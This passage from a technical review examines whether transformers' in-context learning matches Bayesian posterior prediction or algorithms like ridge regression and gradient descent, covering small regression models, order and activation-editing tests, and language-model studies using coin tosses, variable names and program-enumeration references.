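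These results mostly confirm what comparisons of predictions had already found. The method's advantage is clearer on the urn task, where the model predicts the colour of the next ball. With 16 draws in the prompt, comparing posteriors showed the shift from memorizing to generalizing, but comparing predictions didn't. The experiments don't show whether models with very long lists would eventually memorize, since the researchers varied the list's length only at the end of training.

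The method also has a problem on new tasks. For the model trained on eight regression tasks, the posterior recovered from a new task's prompt matched neither reference. Either the model departs from both predictors there or the method's assumptions fail, and Aswadi and colleagues say they can't tell which.

Those assumptions apply to the sequences the model generates, not the ones it trained on. A perfectly trained model would generate exchangeable sequences because its training data are exchangeable, but a real model only approximates this. Weaker conditions are enough in theory, but the researchers checked none of them. Other groups tested TabPFN and either found violations or needed too many samples to reach a conclusion. Agreement with a known posterior is good evidence that the method worked in that case, but disagreement is hard to interpret.

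Each continuation is finite, so the estimate of w is also noisy. With about 60 pairs in eight dimensions, the least-squares estimate of each entry is typically off by about 0.07, even if the model is perfect.

Even a perfect result would describe only the model's input-output behavior. A program that computed ridge regression and then added the right amount of uncertainty would produce the same continuations as a network that stored a full posterior.

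### A test on the y values

Ridge regression, least squares and gradient descent from zero all give estimates of w that are linear in the outputs, so doubling every y in the prompt doubles the estimate. A Bayes-optimal predictor has this property when the prior is normal and centred on zero, but usually not otherwise. Most regression experiments use such a prior, so they can't show this difference.

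Suppose that w is either −1 or +1 with equal probability, that σ² = 0.25, and that the prompt contains the single example (1, 0.3). The likelihood of w = 1 is proportional to exp(−0.7²/0.5) and that of w = −1 to exp(−1.3²/0.5), so w = 1 is about 11 times as likely. The posterior mean is therefore 0.917 − 0.083 = 0.83. In general, for one example at x = 1, it is tanh(y/σ²), which flattens out at 1. This prior has the same mean and variance as N(0, 1), so ridge regression would use a penalty of 0.25:

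| y at x = 1 | Bayes-optimal, w = ±1 | Ridge, penalty 0.25 | Least squares | Gradient descent, 2 steps of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 2.40 | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Training strongly favors the Bayes-optimal predictor. After one example at x = 1, its expected squared error in w is about 0.07, compared with 0.20 for ridge regression.

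The memorizing predictor isn't linear in the outputs either, because each task's weight falls exponentially with its squared error. Raventós and colleagues found that models trained on short task lists closely match this predictor, so those models don't compute ridge regression or gradient descent from zero, at least on their training tasks.

Panwar and colleagues' experiments point the same way for continuous priors. They used a mixture of two normal distributions, and *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) derives the posterior for such priors in noisy regression. In that posterior, each component's mean shifts linearly with the outputs y, but its weight changes nonlinearly. No method linear in y could therefore match the mixture predictor as closely as the transformer does.

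*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* also reports a transformer that behaves like a Bayesian mixture. The gap between the transformer and the reference predictor almost vanished after three or four examples, so the informative prompts are very short.

Panwar and colleagues also tried a prior that no standard method was designed for, in which each w consists of ten entries from −2, −1, 1 and 2, followed by the same ten entries again. A transformer trained on these tasks had lower errors on them than a transformer trained on ±1 vectors had on its own tasks. On tasks from a normal prior, it did worse than the ±1 model. One would expect this specialization from a predictor that has learned its prior. But the researchers couldn't compute the exact posterior mean for the repeated-entry tasks or the ±1 tasks, so these results don't show how close the networks came to it.

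A more direct test would keep the inputs fixed, scale the outputs in the prompt and check whether the prediction follows the tanh curve or a straight line. This test needs no access to the network's internals. The main regression papers instead compare average errors or implied weights over many random prompts. It is unclear whether anyone has published the direct test for a non-normal prior.

If the prediction followed the curve, that would rule out plain gradient descent and ridge regression, but other algorithms would remain possible. For example, with a mixture of normal distributions, a network could run one ridge regression per component in separate heads and average the results. A straight-line prediction would count against the Bayesian account, though the network might be too small to do better. The best single layer of linear attention gives a straight line here at any noise level,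 for the symmetry reasons given earlier.

### Six tests compared

The first four tests in the table concern the function from prompt to prediction, and the last two concern the steps.

| Test | A Bayes-optimal predictor | A fixed algorithm | Found so far | Still open after a positive result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-normal prior | curved in y | ridge, least squares and gradient descent are linear in y | close to Bayes-optimal on a mixture of normals (Panwar and colleagues) | which steps produce the curve |
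| Changed noise in training | penalty becomes σ²/τ² on every prompt | no penalty for least squares; for gradient descent, the equivalent penalty varies with the prompt | best-fitting penalty is σ²/τ² (Akyürek and colleagues) | how the network computes ridge regression |
| Reordered examples | no change | no change, or a small one if the network handles examples in sequence | very little change | nearly everything, since both accounts allow it |
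| Shifted inputs | no change | no change for ridge; fixed-step gradient descent can diverge | large errors | whether limited precision hides a real algorithm |
| Predictions read off at each layer | no prediction | a specific series of estimates | improvement much faster than plain gradient descent | several methods improve at a similar rate |
| Edits to an internal quantity | no prediction, unless the network stores a posterior | a specific change in the output | no known edit to an estimate of w in an ordinary transformer | whether the network also uses other routes |

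The noise test is more informative if the equivalent ridge penalty is calculated separately for each prompt. Four gradient steps of size 0.1 on the two running examples give an estimate of 0.90, the same as ridge regression with a penalty of 0.33. On the first example alone, they give 0.41, which corresponds to a penalty of 1.9. A Bayesian with a normal prior and known noise would use the same penalty for both prompts, so a penalty that changed from prompt to prompt would point to an iterative method stopped before it converged.

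Changing the noise only at test time is less useful, because a Bayesian predictor trained on a single noise level, a ridge routine with a stored penalty and gradient descent with stored step sizes would all compute predictions the same way as before. The ridge-like predictions that Hill and colleagues found on noiseless prompts are therefore compatible with all three.

### Reordering and replacing the examples

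The order of the examples doesn't matter for a Bayesian who believes they are independent given w, or for gradient descent on all of them at once. It does matter for an algorithm that takes one gradient step per example. With a step size of 0.1, the running examples give 0.432 in the original order and 0.444 in reverse.

Order can also matter in a network that approximates gradient descent on all the examples, because in most regression transformers a token can't attend to later ones. With this restriction, the two-layer construction by von Oswald and colleagues predicts 0.756 at x = 1 in the original order and 0.768 in reverse. This difference is small, so the test has to be precise.

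Panwar and colleagues tried 20 orderings of the examples at each prompt length for a transformer trained on ordinary linear regression, and the errors were almost the same for every ordering. But the transformer had no positional encodings, which mark each token's position, and their absence makes this result easier to achieve. The researchers also compared errors rather than predictions, and two different predictions can have the same error.

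Other studies measured how much the predictive distribution changes when the context is reordered. In a logistic regression test in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* (2026), the model first saw datasets from other tasks. Reordering those datasets changed its predictions by a divergence of about 0.0002, while the predictions differed from the exact answer by a divergence of 0.005. In *Incremental Transformer Neural Processes* (2026), a model trained to predict after every example in a one-dimensional regression problem was more accurate and less sensitive to order than a similar model without this training. Order-invariance therefore seems to improve with training rather than being present from the start.

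An order test also needs a control, because a model that ignored its examples would pass it. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) swaps two observations to test order. It also separately changes evidence that should affect the next prediction and evidence that should make no difference given the common cause.

Regression has a similar and stricter test. With known noise, the posterior depends on the examples only through XᵀX and Xᵀy, whatever the prior on w. If we replace the running examples with (1, 0.8) and (2, 2.0), these sums remain 5 and 4.8, so the Bayes-optimal prediction stays the same, as do the predictions of ridge regression, least squares and gradient descent on all the examples. A network that gave a different answer would depart from both accounts, so this test is better at finding flaws in a model than at choosing between the accounts.

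### Changing a quantity inside the network

Akyürek and colleagues trained probes that can decode Xᵀy and w from a transformer's activations, but a network may contain a quantity without using it. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) describes a way to test whether a model uses a hidden variable. The researchers change the part of a token's activations that encodes the variable, leave the visible token alone, and check whether the model's next step follows the edited value. They separately measure how well a linear readout can decode the variable, so that a decodable variable doesn't automatically count as one the model uses.

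*Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported an early success with a transformer trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Editing the activations so that one square changed from white to black also changed the moves that the model predicted as legal to fit the new board. The edit had to be made at every layer from a chosen point onwards, because later layers also draw on earlier positions that the edit hasn't touched. The same difficulty would arise in regression, because a later layer could recompute w from the examples in the prompt.

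For regression, such edits could distinguish between algorithms that give the same final answer. Suppose a network has an estimate of w for the running examples, and we raise it by 0.4 when two gradient steps of size 0.1 remain. Three outcomes are possible:

- If the token for the new input stores w and each layer improves it, as in the *Transformers as Statisticians* construction, each remaining step halves the error. The final estimate is only 0.1 too high.
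- If the tokens store residuals, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the token for the new input only accumulates a prediction. Adding 0.4 to that prediction leaves the final answer 0.4 too high, because the other tokens never register the change.
- If the network computes w directly by matrix inversion and then multiplies it by x, the full 0.4 also remains.

Editing only the prediction therefore can't separate the last two cases. Also editing the residual of one example could, because that would change the answer only in a network that uses residuals.

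The strong Bayesian claim, that the network stores a posterior and updates it, can also be tested this way. After the two running examples, the posterior variance is 0.048, and a third example (1, 1.5) should move the estimate from 0.914 to 1.008. If an edit doubled the stored variance, the network should give the third example more weight and move the estimate to 1.076 instead. A network running plain gradient descent would have no stored variance to edit.

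However, this test would not separate the Bayesian account from every algorithm. Ridge regression using the Sherman–Morrison formula updates the inverse of XᵀX + σ²I with each example, and multiplying that inverse by σ² gives the posterior variance. A network that used this formula would be doing Bayesian updating in the strong sense and also running a textbook algorithm, so no experiment could rule out either description.

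No one seems to have published an experiment that edits an estimate of w, Xᵀy or a stored variance inside an ordinary regression transformer. The closest experiments are the swaps described in the previous section, which Raj and Reddy did mostly in a specially designed regression network and Gibson and colleagues did in a model of Markov chains. The Markov-chain swap supports a claim about the steps the model computes, because the prediction changed as the proposed circuit requires. A similar result for regression would need a quantity encoded simply enough to edit cleanly, but the probes of Akyürek and colleagues worked well only when they were non-linear.

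## Do the findings carry over to large language models?

The Bayesian account roughly describes large language models' predictions, but these models fail exact versions of the tests that small models pass. There is much less evidence that they learn in context by gradient descent.

Large language models differ from the small models in ways that matter for both accounts. They learn to predict the next token of text under log loss, and hardly any of that text consists of regression pairs drawn from a known distribution. Nobody can write down the prior that such training would produce, so computing the Bayes-optimal answer to a prompt requires assuming one. Most deployed models also go through further training, such as instruction tuning, that no longer aims only at predicting text.

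Another difficulty is that language models write numbers as tokens. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (2026) notes that log loss over tokens doesn't directly encode numerical distance. If the right answer is 2.00, a model that puts all its probability on 1.99 gets no credit for being close.

### Locating a concept

The Bayesian account of language models goes back to Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that each training document has a hidden concept θ, which fixes the statistics of its text. To predict the next token, a model has to infer the concept from the text so far:

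p(next | prompt) = Σ_θ p(next | prompt, θ) p(θ | prompt).

This is the memorizing predictor with concepts in place of weight vectors. If a prompt contains "Einstein was German" and "Gandhi was Indian", the probability shifts towards concepts in which a nationality follows a name, so the model can complete a sentence about Marie Curie.

Such a prompt is an unlikely document because it joins unrelated examples. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues proved that the prediction still approaches the best possible one as the number of examples grows, if each example adds more evidence for the right concept than the unnatural joins remove. Their theorem assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly.

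They tested the idea on synthetic documents generated by a mixture of five hidden Markov models, each serving as a concept. Transformers predicted better with more examples and longer ones. They failed on prompts from a concept outside the mixture, as would a predictor that had memorized the five concepts. LSTMs, an older kind of network without attention, did better than the transformers, so this explanation doesn't depend on anything that attention layers compute. The experiment shows that the explanation can hold, but not that it holds for large language models, since real text has no list of concepts to check a model against.

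### A test with coins

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, chose to test the martingale property, a consequence of Bayesian prediction that can be checked without knowing the prior. If the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian's prediction for the next observation must equal the prediction for any later one, averaged over what might come in between.

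Suppose a coin shows three heads in four tosses, and every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the fifth toss is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. If the fifth toss is heads, the probability of heads on the sixth rises to 5/7, and if it is tails, it falls to 4/7. Before the fifth toss, the probability of heads on the sixth is therefore 2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 2/3, the same as for the fifth.

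A model that instead moved to 0.80 after heads and 0.50 after tails would average 0.70. It would have become more confident of heads from imagined data alone. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

They gave models a list of observations, let them continue it many times, and checked whether the continuations drifted. A reference Bayesian model, sampled in the same way, showed how much drift to expect by chance. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 in some experiments:

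| Data | Observations, then continuation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tosses | 50, then 25 | mostly within the expected range, except GPT-4 |
| Coin tosses | 50, then 100 | more frequent violations |
| Draws from N(−1, 1) | 100, then 50 | clear violations in every model but GPT-3.5 |
| Symptoms and diseases, in words | 80, then 40 | violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

They also measured how much the continuations differed. If a model is Bayesian, this spread should shrink at a known rate as the prompt grows. It shrank too slowly for Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while the largest GPT-3 and Mistral came closer to the expected rate.

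Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Their results rule out exact Bayesian prediction for data whose order is irrelevant. However, they acknowledge that small failures add up over a long continuation. If a model departs from its usual behaviour in 1 per cent of steps, a departure occurs in 22 per cent of 25-step continuations and 63 per cent of 100-step ones.

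The martingale property also holds only for a Bayesian who believes order is irrelevant. A list of 0s and 1s in ordinary text might be a pattern, a code or a record that changes over time, and a Bayesian who allowed for these possibilities could fail the test. The test therefore can't show whether the violations occur because the models aren't doing Bayesian inference or because their priors allow order to matter.

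### What order effects cost

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models violate these conditions and ask how much the violations reduce accuracy. They compare a model's log loss with that of a Bayesian reference. The model's excess loss, averaged over possible orders of the examples, splits into two parts. One is the excess loss of a predictor that averages the model's probabilities over all the orders. The other, which is never negative, is the extra loss from using a single order instead of this average.

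The second part can be small even when the order visibly affects the predictions. Suppose the Bayesian probability of heads is 2/3, and a model gives 0.60 for one order of the tosses and 0.73 for another. Their average is about right, and using a single order adds only about 0.015 bits to the expected log loss per prediction.

After 256 coin tosses, the excess loss was 0.020 bits for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and 0.011 bits for the 14-billion-parameter one. These figures are small, but an exact Bayesian who has seen 256 tosses loses only about 0.003 bits by not knowing the coin's bias. Part of the excess may come from the scoring, which mixes a uniform guess into the model's probabilities with 1 per cent weight.

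Chlon and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities are closer to the Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, most clearly on short prompts. This test is easy to pass, because the observed frequencies give probability zero to any symbol that hasn't appeared yet.

They trace the order effects to positional encoding, partly by training models from scratch with different encodings. Positional encoding can't be the only possible source, because the causal mask, which hides later tokens, was enough by itself to make the two-layer construction in the previous section slightly sensitive to order. Rezaee (2026) also names the mask as a source in *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of language models on structured data.

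The reply therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Falck and colleagues tested. Averaging over orders removes the error caused by order effects but not the averaged predictor's own error. Chlon and colleagues also score predictions on supplied data, whereas the coin-toss violations became frequent when models continued from their own output for 100 steps.

### The claim of implicit gradient descent

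Dai and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, extended the algorithmic account to language models. Their argument starts from the form of a weight update. When gradient descent trains a linear layer W on examples with inputs xᵢ, the result is

W + Σ eᵢxᵢᵀ,

where eᵢ is an error signal for example i, scaled by the step size. Linear attention adds Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) to the output for a query q, which is the same as applying the matrix Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ to q. Attention to the examples therefore acts like a temporary weight update, with keys as inputs and values as error signals.

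This identity is only a matter of form, since any sum over examples would satisfy it. The update is gradient descent only if the values vᵢ are errors on some loss. That holds in von Oswald and colleagues' construction, where the values are residuals, but the identity doesn't imply that it holds in a language model.

Dai and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on text classification, comparing GPT models that saw examples in the prompt with the same models after fine-tuning on those examples by gradient descent. The two procedures led to similar predictions and similar changes in the attention outputs, and Dai and colleagues concluded that language models implicitly perform gradient descent.

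*In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch et al., 2023) showed that this comparison lacked an adequate baseline. Untrained models, which can't learn in context, scored about as high on the similarity measures as trained ones, so high scores don't indicate a shared learning procedure.

Fine-tuning and in-context learning also differ in how information flows through the model. In fine-tuning, the update to a layer depends on errors passed back from all the layers above it. In-context learning happens in a forward pass, where each layer finishes before the layers above it run. A variant of gradient descent that respects this limit matched in-context learning better, but the match was still limited.

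In *Do Pretrained Transformers Really Learn In-context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen and colleagues (2023) objected that much of the evidence for gradient descent comes from models with hand-built weights or models trained specifically on in-context problems. They compared in-context learning with fine-tuning in LLaMA-7B and found that the two change the model's output distribution differently.

The order of the examples also often affects a language model's predictions, but it makes no difference to gradient descent on all the examples at once. As in the regression tests, this sensitivity alone doesn't rule out every form of gradient descent. Together with the untrained baseline, though, it leaves little support for the claim that language models trained on text run gradient descent.

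### Regression prompts for language models

Several studies have given language models numerical prompts similar to those in the small-model experiments. Chlon and colleagues listed pairs x, y as plain numbers and compared a 7-billion-parameter model's probabilities for the next digit of y with the exact Bayesian probabilities. The divergence between the two fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100 with one input, and from 0.67 to 0.32 with two.

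These are lower bounds on the divergence for the whole number, since grouping outcomes by digit can only hide differences. Agarwal and colleagues' small transformer, trained on regression, had a divergence of about 0.05 bits for the whole distribution after six examples in three dimensions. So the language model moves toward the Bayesian answer but remains much further from it than the small transformer, even with far more data and an easier problem.

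Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew functions from Gaussian processes and gave Qwen-3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters up to 49 noisy examples of each function. The models' errors generally approached those of Gaussian-process regression, which is Bayes-optimal for this task. They were well below the errors of a method that copies the y of the nearest x.

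The comparison is less demanding than it looks, because any sensible smoothing of the data would give an average absolute error between about 0.025 and 0.036. Akata and colleagues report a variance of 0.001 for both the functions and the noise. With these variances, always answering 0 gives an error of about 0.036, and knowing the function exactly gives 0.025. Copying the y of an example with an identical x also gives 0.036, because the copied value has its own noise.

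They also tried to infer the models' prior by finding the Gaussian process under which the models' answers were most probable. For functions of one variable, this was a process that produces very rough functions. But a rough process spreads its predictions widely, so it gives moderate probability to almost any answer. Even the predictions of a smooth Gaussian process looked more probable under the rough one. Correcting for this effect changed the result in some cases, so the inferred prior is uncertain. Fine-tuning on smooth functions lowered the models' errors on such functions, as expected if training data shape the prior.

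The most informative study, *Variable names provide priors* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), changes the prior without changing any numbers. It tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-397B on 25 tasks built from physical formulas. In one task, the bending of a beam is proportional to 1/(width × depth³). Width and depth were equal in every example, so the numbers did not determine which one is cubed. For a new beam of width 1 and depth 2, the correct formula gives 1/8, and the formula with width and depth swapped gives 1/2.

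With the correct names, the models' predictions followed the true formula. When the researchers swapped the two names, the predictions usually reversed, and with neutral names they showed no preference. The models therefore got information from the names that the examples could not provide.

Ma and colleagues then replaced some examples with ones that contradicted the names. Their score is +1 for predictions that follow the names and −1 for predictions that follow the contradicting examples. When all five examples contradicted the names, the score fell to −0.86 without names but only to −0.24 with them.

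In a longer version with 20 examples, they fitted a Bayesian observer to prompts with up to five contradicting examples and used it to predict the influence of the names in prompts with 8 to 20 contradicting examples. The correlation between predicted and observed influence was between 0.87 and 0.997 for four of the five models. DeepSeek-V3.2 hardly used the names, and the observer predicted their influence on it poorly.

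Predicting new cases from a fitted prior is a better test than fitting all the data at once. But the influence of the names simply declines as contradictions accumulate, and many smooth curves would correlate well with four points on such a decline. Ma and colleagues describe their evidence as behavioural and leave the mechanism open.

On 20 real datasets, the language models clearly beat standard methods when given variable names and five examples, but this lead had almost disappeared with 100 examples. Without the names, they did worse than TabPFN from 25 examples on. Their advantage therefore comes mainly from knowledge about the variables, and a network trained for regression makes better use of the numbers. Such results could be inflated if the models saw the datasets in training, and Rezaee's review describes tabular benchmarks where good few-shot scores can't be distinguished from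 memorization. Ma and colleagues included six datasets released after the models' training cutoffs and found similar results on them.

### Scoring against every short program

Ozelim and Zenil (2026), in *Measuring in-context algorithmic reasoning in language models against an exact Bayes-optimal reference*, built a problem where a declared prior makes the exact answer computable. They enumerated all 86 million valid programs of up to 13 instructions in a simple programming language whose five instructions act on a tape of bits. A program's prior probability halves with every extra unit of length.

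The reference prediction uses only the programs that reproduce every example, and weights each program's answer by its prior probability. Suppose three programs reproduce the examples, with prior weights 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64. If the first outputs 01 for the new input and the other two output 11, then 01 gets probability 8/11. This is the memorizing predictor without noise, and with programs in place of tasks.

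Ozelim and Zenil evaluated 105 model configurations, from open models with 0.8 billion parameters to GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.5. The models saw either up to eight input–output examples from a hidden program or a program's output revealed one bit at a time. Only 81 configurations, covering 46 models, exposed the token probabilities needed for comparison with the reference. The score is 1 for an exact match with the reference and 0.5 for a fixed predictor that treats 0, 1 and "end" as equally likely at every step.

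| Measure | Reference | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers after eight examples | 100% | 62% on average, 92% at best |
| Score for matching the reference's probabilities | 1 | below 0.5 for 45 of 46 models |
| Correct answers later lost, with more examples | 1 for every 9 gained | 1 for every 2 gained |

Larger models gave more correct answers but showed no detectable improvement in matching the probabilities. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 0.43, and a GPT-5.6 model scored 0.33. In 41 per cent of their wrong answers, the models copied the output of one of the examples.

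The low scores don't show that the models reason badly from what they were told. The prompt mentions a fixed program but not the language, the prior or the length limit, so a perfect Bayesian with another prior would also score below 1. The test set also isn't a random sample from the prior, because Ozelim and Zenil selected outputs of at least three bits, while the reference often predicts an earlier end. On the revealed sequences, the reference's log loss was 2.65 bits per symbol, worse than the 1.59 from assigning equal probability to each symbol, and 39 of 80 configurations predicted the data better than the reference did.

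Disagreement over when the output ends accounts for 89 per cent of the divergence on this task. When the researchers scored only the bits, 69 of the 80 configurations still fell below the corresponding baseline, but the ranking of the models changed almost completely. The comparisons between model generations and sizes are therefore weak evidence of how the models predict the bits.

Two of the results depend less on the prior. The models' average log loss on the revealed sequences was worse than it would have been from assigning equal probabilities, and at the first position, where the output can't end, the median model assigned a probability of 0.44 to ending. Chat training could have caused the second result, but the researchers didn't test this.

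The other result is that the models lost correct answers. In a problem without noise, a new example never lowers the probability of the true program, whatever the prior. But a Bayesian predictor can switch from a correct answer to a wrong one if a wrong program that it prefers still fits the examples, so a reversal alone doesn't rule out Bayesian prediction. However, the reference lost correct answers only at the first or second example and always recovered them, whereas nearly a quarter of the answers that the models once had right were wrong at the end.

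### How much transfers

The general finding that a model combines a prior from training with evidence from the prompt carries over best from small models to large ones. This is expected in theory because the argument that log loss favours the posterior predictive distribution applies to a mixture of documents as well as to a mixture of regression tasks. The variable-name experiments also show the expected trade-off in four current models.

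The near-optimal performance does not carry over to language models. Garg and colleagues tested their transformer on the same distribution of tasks they trained it on. For a language model, a list of number pairs is closer to the unfamiliar inputs on which Hill and colleagues' models failed. Instruction tuning weakens the theoretical argument further, because it replaces the training objective that the argument assumes. Ozelim and Zenil could compare models at each stage in two model families. In both, the base model matched their reference better than its instruction-tuned version, though mainly in predicting where outputs end.

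The task-diversity threshold has no direct counterpart either, since text doesn't come as a list of M tasks that one could count and lengthen.

Little of the evidence for a specific algorithm carries over. The strongest results depend on linear attention, weights that researchers can compare with a construction, and a known quantity such as w to look for. The language-model studies compare outputs or overall changes in activations, and the untrained baseline shows how misleading such measures can be. Language models might still run an iterative procedure on numerical prompts, but nobody has traced one the way Gibson and colleagues traced the circuits for Markov chains.
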